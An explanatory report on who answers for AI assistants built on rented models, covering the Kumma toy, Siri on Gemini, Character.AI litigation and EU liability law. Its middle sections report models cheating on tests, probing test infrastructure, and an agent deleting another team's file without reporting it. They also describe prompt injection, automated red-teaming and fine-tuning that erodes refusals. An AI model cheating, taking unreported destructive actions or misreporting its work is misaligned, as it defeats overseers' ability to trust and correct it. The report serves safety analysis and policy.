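OpenAI's suspension removed Kumma's default model within a day of the report. It may also have encouraged FoloToy to withdraw its whole range, but FoloToy attributed that decision to PIRG's findings, and the bad publicity alone might have led to it.

The suspension did not keep Kumma off the market for long, because FoloToy had built the bear to work with several models. Mistral's model, which had explained how to light a match, was already an option before the suspension. Once FoloToy moved to Coze, OpenAI could no longer see the conversations, and what it had learned about the bear would help a new supplier only if someone passed it on. A careless company that loses one supplier also has an incentive to choose another that scrutinizes its products less.

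FoloToy might not need a new supplier. Landymore points out that it could have opened another account under a different name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published. Checking customers' legal identities would make it harder to open another account, but OpenAI cannot block use of the published models, because anyone can run them without an account.

Providers could close some of these gaps by telling one another which developers they have suspended and why. This would have warned ByteDance about Kumma before it supplied the replacement. But it would also let a few large companies together shut a smaller one out of the market, including one whose assistant competes with theirs. A shared list would therefore need a published standard of evidence, a way to appeal, and a way to get off the list, such as passing an independent test like the ones PIRG later ran on Kumma.

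Suspension can also hurt the people it should protect. Harding recalls the Moxie, an $800 robot that stopped working when its maker, Embodied, went out of business. Parents had to explain to their children why their companion could no longer talk. Kumma offered a choice of models, which weakened OpenAI's suspension but also made it less likely that the toy would stop talking. For less serious failures, a provider could impose a stricter filter or a deadline for repairs instead of ending the toy's access to the model.

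### Congress, California and the shops

Ten days after PIRG's March study, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate AI toy companies for deceptive marketing and COPPA violations. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they also urged the agency to seek court orders halting deceptive sales. They questioned why OpenAI, which says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, would work with Mattel. They did not ask the FTC to make model providers vet their customers. The agency had already ordered OpenAI and six other companies in September 2025 to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers.

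Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal separately asked toy companies what safeguards they used, according to *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* by the child advocacy group Fairplay. Fairplay and its allies urged the companies to publish their answers.

California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill to halt sales of companion chatbot toys for under-18s for four years, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). By November, ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) was describing restrictions that would pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January. A pause would apply whichever model a toy uses, so a toymaker could not avoid it by changing model supplier, but it would also stop sales of toys that had passed PIRG's tests.

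Retailers acted sooner. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged, as Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. PIRG's 2026 tests had found that Alilo's bunny still gave sexually explicit answers, a year after the company promised a detailed review, and that a panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe.

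Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko and Curio, according to Fairplay. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon told PIRG that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. This makes a retailer responsible for vetting that most model providers had skipped. Amazon can refuse a toy whichever model it runs on, but an approved toy could switch to a different model, so approval would have to cover later changes too. The rule might not have stopped Kumma, because FoloToy was selling the bear through its own website when PIRG bought one in 2025.

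## Siri on Google's Gemini and what retraining does to a model's refusals

Apple does far more of the safety work on Siri than FoloToy did on Kumma. Siri AI, the new version of Apple's phone assistant, arrived with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026 (Christoffel, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, 2026). Apple built the underlying models with Google's Gemini technology, even though Google offers a competing assistant on Android phones. Apple writes Siri's safety rules and says it designed the service so that neither company can read users' requests. This protects privacy and stops Google from studying a rival's customers, but it also prevents the monitoring a model provider would normally do.

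### Which of Apple's models derive from Gemini

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement published on 12 January (Google, 2026). They said that Apple's next foundation models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". At its developer conference in June, Apple presented five models that it describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

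| Model | Where it runs | What it is for | What Apple has said about Gemini's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday tasks | Apple refined it using Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation | The same |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most server requests | The same |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Making and editing images | The same |
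| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning, using tools | Apple built it with Google, using Gemini technology |

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Engineers call this distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips* (2026).

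These statements do not establish whether Apple started training from Gemini's own weights. Apple says that all its models "shared a common initial foundation", but does not say whose. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* reports the view of Macworld's Jason Cross that four of the models are customised versions of Gemini and that AFM 3 Cloud Pro is essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data. Federighi's remark rules out an exact copy of a model Google sells, but not a closely related model. The Next Web puts the largest model at 1.2 trillion parameters and the deal at roughly $1 billion a year, but neither figure appears in the joint statement or in Apple's technical accounts.

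What Siri refuses depends partly on how Apple used Gemini. If Apple started with Gemini's weights, it also started with the refusals Google had trained into them, though its own training may have weakened some. If Apple's models learned only from Gemini's answers, they picked up only the refusals in those answers, and a set of answers about calendars and essays would include few. Apple has to test its finished models in either case, because Google's test results for Gemini would not apply to them.

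### Who writes Siri's safety rules

Apple says it did the later training itself, using fine-tuning on examples and several stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for better answers. It has its own list of sensitive subjects and trains its models to handle them carefully in each language it supports. Separate guardrail models, also specific to each language, provide another check. Before release, people test the models by trying to provoke bad answers, and native speakers refine those tests.

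Google may still have a role in fixing the model. MacDailyNews, summarising a report by The Information from before the June conference, wrote that Apple could fine-tune Gemini to fit its own safety guidelines and could ask Google for broader changes to the model. The companies have not published those terms. The same report said prototypes of the new Siri carried no Google branding, whereas Siri's existing hand-off to ChatGPT names OpenAI. A user who gets a harmful answer from the new Siri would therefore have little reason to complain to anyone but Apple. The EU's AI Act has a separate test for whether retraining makes Apple the model's provider in law.

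Apple has published much less about the results of its safety work than about the quality of its models' answers. Its human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers to the 2025 server model's on 64.7% of prompts, and the older model's on 8.7%. Apple gives no such figure for refusals, and says only that its latest models "show significant progress" in following its principles for responsible AI. It has the staff and money to do safety work well, but outsiders cannot yet judge the results from what it has published.

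### What Google can see

Requests that a phone cannot handle go to Private Cloud Compute, the server system Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that a server use personal data only to answer the request. The server must not keep the data afterward, even in debugging logs, and nobody but the user may see it, including Apple's staff. Until this year, such requests ran only on Apple's chips in data centres Apple controlled. The most demanding ones now run on infrastructure that Apple neither owns nor operates (InfoQ, 2026).

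Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company intends to keep Google out of the servers it uses in Google's data centres. An Apple device will trust a server only if Apple has cryptographically approved its software. The servers' NVIDIA and Intel chips protect data while they process it. Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system to guard against tampering in the supply chain. For parts that could leak personal data, security hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Apple also promises to publish the software so that researchers can inspect it, and its security bounty programme covers the new servers.

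There is less independent evidence for the Google Cloud part. Ernst & Young's *Independent Service Auditor's Assurance Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls over Private Cloud Compute, but only for a period that ended on 30 April 2026, before the expansion. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer, and The Next Web noted then that nobody had published an independent audit of the Google Cloud tier. The Next Web also reported that the contract bars Google from training on Apple users' data. That clause matters mainly if the design fails, since a working design never gives Google readable data to train on.

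Google hosts AFM 3 Cloud Pro but cannot monitor the traffic or add a filter, because Apple's devices would reject software that Apple had not approved. This puts Google closer to the position of a company that has published its model's weights, except that Google could still stop supplying the servers.

### What replaces Google's monitoring

Neither Apple nor Google has a record of Siri traffic like the 55 days of traffic that Google kept from ordinary Gemini API customers. If someone posted a prompt that got Siri to explain how to make a poison, Apple could reproduce the fault and update its guardrails that day, but it could not count how many people had already used the prompt. Google would hear of the fault only if somebody reported it, so it might leave the same weakness in Gemini for other customers.

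Apple relies instead on testing before release, on guardrails that can work without storing a conversation, and on feedback from users. Feedback works well for errors such as wrong train times but badly for dangerous help, because the person who wanted the help won't report getting it. Apple may also be planning break reminders to limit overuse. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI might display break reminders in long conversations*, found references to them in the code of iOS 27, though such code does not always become a feature.

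The trade is easier to defend for Siri than for a small companion app, because Siri handles private messages and calendars and Apple can pay for extensive testing. A start-up that demanded the same secrecy could hide a careless product from the only company that could notice it. But even for Siri, without monitoring, safety depends more on the model's refusals, which retraining can damage.

### What fine-tuning and attached documents do to refusals

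*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) brings together several experiments on what changes when a company builds a product around a model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken their safety training, even when nobody intended it. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce refusals. If a travel company trains a model on thousands of conversations in which the assistant always does what the customer asks, it rewards compliance and never refusal. The company could end up with a better booking agent that also answers questions the original model would have declined.

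Reinforcement learning can have side effects too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. This is a different fault from a lost refusal, but both mean that whoever retrains a model, which for Siri is Apple, has to test it for behaviour the training wasn't meant to change.

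An assistant maker can also make a model less safe without training it. Many assistants use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and attaches them to the user's question. An and colleagues (2025), whom Goh and colleagues cite, found that adding retrieval can make a model less safe. Providers probably do much of their safety training on questions that arrive alone, so a harmful question surrounded by ten pages of documents may not resemble anything the model was trained to refuse. Goh and colleagues also cite two studies in which small changes to the system prompt, or to its length, compromised safety, so adding a paragraph about refunds to the system prompt could affect how an assistant answers a question about drugs.

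Stricter prompts help, but how much depends on the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Cheating included looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. With no instruction about cheating, all but one of the models cheated. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the rate of cheating across the models from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under that prompt, and instructions against cheating increased it in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. An assistant maker therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

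### Why testing the model alone misses some risks

Neumann and Singh generalize from such findings, using "cascade" to describe how prompts, filters, documents and tools affect one another as data passes through an assistant. In one of their examples, a workplace chatbot turned a remark about stress into a formal report. They compare such systems to a blended soup. When it tastes wrong, nobody can pick out the ingredient responsible, and the combination itself may be at fault. Faults are even harder to trace in assistants that choose their own tools, because the combination can change with every request and a tester has no fixed product to examine.

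Testing a model and its filter separately can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly answers 2% of dangerous requests and the filter misses 5% of them. If the two fail independently, only 0.1% of dangerous requests get past both. But if the filter misses the same odd wordings that fool the model, as many as 2% get past. The separate test results would be the same in both cases. A filter built from the same foundation as the model it checks could well share its weaknesses, and Apple does not say what its guardrail models derive from.

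Testing the whole assistant avoids this problem. Goh and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested two public chatbots this way. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then applied templates of known attacks to produce 33,600 harder ones. They sent prompts to each finished chatbot as a user would and measured how often it answered safely. The two chatbots responded quite differently because they were set up differently. The developers could fix the problems the tests exposed before release.

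The result of such a test depends on what the assistant maker counts as safe. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner, worried about liability, wants it to avoid any question about self-harm. A kind and accurate reply would then fail the test. That standard protects the owner, but a customer in crisis would be better off with the reply. Assistant makers should run these tests, but they shouldn't have sole control over how the replies are graded.

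### Dangers that belong in the model

Model providers still share responsibility for safety, even if whole products should be tested too. Goh and colleagues warn that their method could shift the burden of testing away from the companies that develop the most advanced models, and they intend it to add to those companies' own tests. If 500 assistants use one model, a single fix to keep that model from helping with biological weapons protects them all.

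Some protections are possible only during the original training. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (July 2026) describes a method that steers knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses into separate modules as the model learns. The developer can then keep a module for some customers and delete it for others. For example, it could delete advanced virology from a model used as a travel assistant. If the deletion works, a badly written prompt or faulty filter cannot expose that knowledge, and users cannot talk the model into revealing it. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary bookings shouldn't restore it either.

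The same digest reports that OpenAI made progress on prompt injection by training the model to resist it, although the hostile text enters through the assistant maker's software. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and it succeeded more often than human testers. OpenAI then used such attacks in training GPT-5.6, and substantially fewer injections worked. Every assistant running on GPT-5.6 benefited without any change to its own software.

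Deletion would not have prevented Kumma's problem, though, because where people keep kitchen knives is common knowledge, and it became dangerous only in a child's toy. A provider can remove knowledge that almost no customer needs and train the model to resist attacks that threaten every customer, but the assistant maker has to deal with ordinary information that becomes harmful in its own product.

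### How much the choice of supplier matters

An assistant maker's most important safety decision may be which model to buy. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often a model cheats while doing ordinary work as an agent. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, Faisal reports. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

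| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, while the strictest prompt in Kouremetis's study cut cheating roughly fourfold. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good prompt cannot make up for a badly chosen model. Small differences in the table mean little, because Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

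The supplier's name alone is a poor guide to a model's safety. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. An assistant maker that switches to a cheaper model from the same company could lose most of the safety it expected. Models also rank differently depending on the risk. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose assistant reads strangers' emails might reasonably choose a different model from one whose assistant manages shared files.

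Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that a buyer wants to know "there is reasonable alignment in there by default". The tests measure that default alignment, before an assistant maker adds its own prompts, documents and filters. Apple has retrained its models and says it uses none of the ones Google sells, so the results are weak evidence about Siri, and finding out how often it cheats would require testing it directly.

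## Lawsuits that ask whether a technology supplier answers for the product

When an assistant injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the company that supplied the technology owes compensation alongside the company that sold the product. The contract between the two companies cannot settle this, because the injured person never agreed to it. An early American ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the chatbot app Character.AI.

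### The claims against Character.AI and Google

Character.AI lets people chat with fictional characters and imitations of real people. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She claimed that the app was a defective product and that the companies had been negligent, hadn't warned of its dangers, and had deceived users. Many characters insisted they were real people, and some posed as licensed therapists. The app didn't confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

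Garcia sued Google because of its history with Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had developed the conversational model LaMDA as Google engineers. According to her complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left to start their own company that November. Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, it rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

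Character Technologies built its own model, so it was both model provider and assistant maker. Garcia alleged that Google had invented that model and built its first version, not that the app sent requests to a Google model through an API. Only some of the reasoning in *Garcia* therefore applies to an assistant that uses another company's model through an API.

### The component-part ruling

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so Conway made no finding about what Google had done.

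Under the Florida law she applied, a component's maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. A supplier can also be liable for how its component was used, but only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Google argued that none of its technology had gone into the app. Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. She cited a case in which brand-name drug companies were not suppliers to a generic manufacturer that had copied their label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's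 specialised chips. Conway held that this degree of involvement, if true, could count as substantial participation. She contrasted it with a case in which a car-seat maker had not participated substantially merely by designing the seats with the car company. The alleged defect was that the model's human manner led Sewell to read too much into its words.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. That claim requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing; overlooking warning signs is not enough. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on LaMDA's dangers and to cloud services that Google had tailored to Character.AI's needs. Conway distinguished these services from those in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about terrorist content, because Twitter had offered the same service to everyone.

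Product liability law generally covers only products (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*), so the defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

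### What the test would mean for an API supplier

A model rented through an API is more clearly a component than anything Google allegedly gave Character.AI, because the assistant cannot work without it. Deciding whether the model is defective is harder. A court would probably trace Kumma's answers about knives to a defect in FoloToy's toy, but it could more easily blame the model for the sexual role play.

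If the model isn't defective, an injured user would have to show that the provider substantially participated in building the model into the assistant. Selling the same API to every customer probably isn't enough, since even the seat maker's joint design work wasn't. A provider is more exposed to liability if it retrains a model for one customer and hosts the result, or if it builds a model jointly with its customer, as Apple says it and Google did.

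This gives providers an incentive to avoid safety work, because a provider that helps a companion app design its crisis responses participates more in the product than one that only supplies the model. Liability for aiding and abetting has a similar effect. A provider that searches its stored traffic and finds an app hiding crisis numbers has actual knowledge, and if it keeps supplying the app, it is worse off in court than a provider that agreed to store nothing. Courts could reduce this incentive by counting safety help as evidence of care, but Conway had no reason to address the point.

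### Google's denial and the settlement

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025) that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called the component-part holding historic but acknowledged that the judge had not decided who should win the case. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Character.AI also stressed that the judge had not ruled on all its arguments.

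In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle the case, along with others from Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

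So no jury decided whether Google had supplied any part of Character.AI's model, whether the app was defective, or whether it caused Sewell's death. Other courts can adopt Conway's reasoning but don't have to. The lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT won't settle whether a model supplier is responsible for another company's assistant, because OpenAI makes both the model and the assistant.

### When the company that sold the product cannot pay

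Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlement was announced. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs, Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's own filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

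When a company goes bankrupt, its money usually goes first to lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy, and its victims share whatever is left with its other creditors. Suppose $50 million is left and the company owes ordinary creditors $50 million. If it also loses lawsuits worth $100 million and all these claims rank equally, each plaintiff gets a third of what the court awarded.

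The families normally can't sue whoever buys the business, either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims. Disney's bid for a licence is the opening offer for some of those assets. In early December another announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, reported a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform. The company said the service would keep running. If the court approves the sale free of existing claims, the app could continue under a new owner with no liability to its earlier victims.

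One reason for claimants to sue Google is that it could pay a large judgment. Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against its co-defendants, so a claim against a supplier can continue when the claim against the start-up stops. A supplier's wealth is not evidence that it did anything wrong. But if the law protects the supplier completely, the family bears whatever the start-up cannot pay, and the supplier has less reason to check whether its customers are insured.

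### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries it generates in response to searches. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is also suing Google in Ontario after one of its summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender.

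Schneier, a security specialist, applies the old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company is not liable for the words it carries, but a newspaper is liable for what it chooses to print. Ordinary search results lead readers to other people's pages, while an AI summary rewrites those pages, which Schneier considers closer to publishing. He also cites Air Canada, which was held responsible for a discount its chatbot promised, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

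Google supplied both the model and the product, so the Munich court didn't have to decide which of two companies was responsible. But its reasoning suggests that the assistant's maker would be, because the answers are part of that company's business and appear under its name, whoever trained the model. If Siri falsely accused a musician of a crime, Apple could not easily avoid responsibility by saying that the words came from a model built with Google's technology.

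That would not necessarily clear the model provider. The comparison with telephone companies fails here because a telephone network transmits what a caller says, whereas a model composes the answer. But the provider does not decide to publish that answer and may not know which product it appears in. The ruling is consistent with either view. It also may not last, as Schneier acknowledges when he writes "if the German ruling holds".

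The reasoning is also harder to apply when an assistant acts for its user. Schneier argues that an AI agent should count as the agent of whoever deploys it, but Instinct's terms make the assistant the user's agent. If it buys the wrong ticket, the company and the user could each say that the other had deployed it. It is probably better to treat the company as the deployer, because only the company can add a confirmation step.

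### An injury under the EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer than either ruling. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. It determines who pays after an injury, whereas the EU AI Act sets duties in advance. It treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, so a claimant doesn't have to win the argument Garcia did about whether software is a product or a service. Its definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs to function, which very probably covers a rented model.

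Suppose a start-up launches a shopping assistant in January 2027 on a model it rents through an API. A woman in Lyon tells the assistant she is allergic to peanuts, but it later orders her a sauce that contains them. Her injuries cost her €200,000.

She can claim against the start-up without proving it was careless, but she has to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. A shopping assistant that ignores an allergy it has on record should meet the test for a defect.

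Her claim against the model provider depends on what went wrong. If the start-up's software left the allergy out of the prompt, the model could not take it into account, and only the start-up is liable. If the prompt mentioned the allergy and the model still selected the sauce, she can argue that the model was a defective component. The provider would reply that all models make occasional mistakes and that the start-up should have checked the ingredients with ordinary software. This defence is serious because the directive excuses a component's maker when the defect comes from the design of the finished product. It would be weaker if the provider had advertised the model as reliable for this kind of shopping.

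If both companies are liable, she can collect the full €200,000 from either one, so she could still recover it from the provider if the start-up had gone bankrupt. If the start-up pays her, it can seek a contribution from the provider under national law, but a liability cap like OpenAI's may limit what it recovers. The directive forbids contracts that limit what a company owes the injured person, but it does not restrict most arrangements between the companies.

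The woman cannot see the prompt, so the directive also helps her with evidence. A court can order either company to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can make a similar presumption when the technology is too complex for her to prove the defect and she has shown that one is likely. A provider that stores no traffic may have little to disclose, so the start-up's records could decide the case.

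The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as a wasted plane ticket. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a start-up builds a model supplied this way into its assistant, the start-up alone is liable for the model's defects.

Liability for bad advice is less certain, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An assistant maker could make the same argument about a harmful answer, but would probably have less success, since the claimant can blame the software that generated the answer. The argument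 fails altogether if the assistant bought the sauce itself, because the harm then comes from a purchase rather than from information.

### Strict liability for model providers

Some proposals would go further and impose strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm regardless of negligence or intent. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the law in many places on keeping a tiger, whose owner is liable if it hurts someone despite every precaution. A similar rule for AI would require a claimant to show only that the AI caused the harm, while the EU directive also requires them to show a defect.

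Under such a rule, a provider would owe the same compensation whether or not it had checked its traffic, so it would gain nothing by not checking. OpenAI, for example, would have had a strong financial reason to ask whether a new customer was making a toy.

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom JURIST quotes, objects that courts see the harm in front of them but not the benefits AI brings elsewhere, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. Kahn adds that strict liability could also push AI companies into their customers' markets and curtail open-source AI. A company that gives away a model's weights earns nothing from most users and cannot monitor them, so it cannot price the risk.

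The pressure on suppliers to enter their customers' markets matters more for assistants. Suppose a companion app takes in $1 million a year in subscriptions and pays its model provider $50,000, while the expected harm to its users is $200,000. If the provider alone must pay for that harm, it has to raise its price several times over or drop the customer. If it sold the companion itself, it would face a similar risk but collect the whole $1 million, and it could run age checks and testing. If it did so, strict liability would have helped eliminate an independent competitor.

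This objection is strongest when the provider bears all the liability. The $200,000 of harm exists under any rule, and users bear it if neither company pays. A law could make both companies liable and require the assistant maker to carry insurance. The provider could then recover its share of the loss from the insurer even if the assistant maker failed, so it would have less reason to take over the business. Some of the pressure would remain, because insurance would still cost a small company proportionately more than a large one.

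The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. The draft has one Republican backer and is not law. There is a good argument for this liability when an agent doing an ordinary task breaks into a stranger's computer, because the stranger never agreed to anyone's terms and the developer is usually best placed to train the model not to do it. The draft may do less for someone like Sewell Setzer, because a court might not regard the assistant's own user as a third party.

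Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) favours a duty of care instead, for both chatbot developers and the companies that deploy the chatbots. Both would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. A careful provider would have less to fear from this than from strict liability, and so less reason to drop small customers. But a family would have to prove what reasonable care required of each company, and each could argue that the missing precaution was the other's job.

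## The EU AI Act's duties for model providers and assistant makers

Under the EU's AI Act, model providers must document their models for the companies that build on them, and providers of the most capable models must also guard against large-scale dangers. Assistant makers must tell people they are dealing with an AI. But for an ordinary assistant, the Act leaves much of the everyday work of refusing requests, monitoring use and setting the assistant's values to whichever company chooses to do it.

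### How the Act would classify Instinct

Instinct's maker, Spear Street, has not said whether the assistant operates in Europe, as Constantin notes. If Instinct opened to customers in France using a model rented through an API, the company that trained the model would be the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally apply that term to a model that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Spear Street would be the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product. The Act calls the provider of a system built on such a model a "downstream provider", even if the model is its own, so OpenAI is both a model provider and a downstream provider when it sells Dots.

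A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A law firm that gave Instinct to its staff would be a deployer, but someone using it to book their own holiday would not.

Instinct probably runs some downloaded models too. The company that published the weights normally remains the model's provider. But if that company had clearly excluded use in the EU, for example in the licence, and Spear Street used the model there anyway, the Commission would treat Spear Street as the provider. The start-up could then have all of a provider's duties for a model whose training data it has never seen.

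### What model providers owe the companies that build on them

Article 53 requires every model provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Most important for assistant makers, the provider must also give downstream providers enough information about the model's capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own obligations. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the usage policy, the maximum input length and the sources of the training data.

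The annex does not list the results of safety tests, which belong in the documentation that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, can request. A company building a companion app might therefore learn how much text the model can read at once, but not how often it responds badly to a suicidal user. The company could reasonably argue that such a weakness is a "limitation" the provider has to disclose. That reading would also cover OpenAI's warning that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which FoloToy needed to know.

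Even a model provider's good documentation will be generic. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider has to record known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how a particular bank's use of the model will change the risks.

Providers that release models under free and open-source licences don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission's reason is that they already publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. But weights don't come with a list of known weaknesses, so a start-up that downloads a model may have to find the weaknesses itself.

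Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause widespread harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. They must keep assessing the risks as long as the model is in use. A provider cannot avoid the category by showing that its safeguards work, because the Commission counts safeguards as a way of meeting the duties.

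The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific measures. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these covers a talking toy bear that tells a child where to find knives. The code also suggests safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

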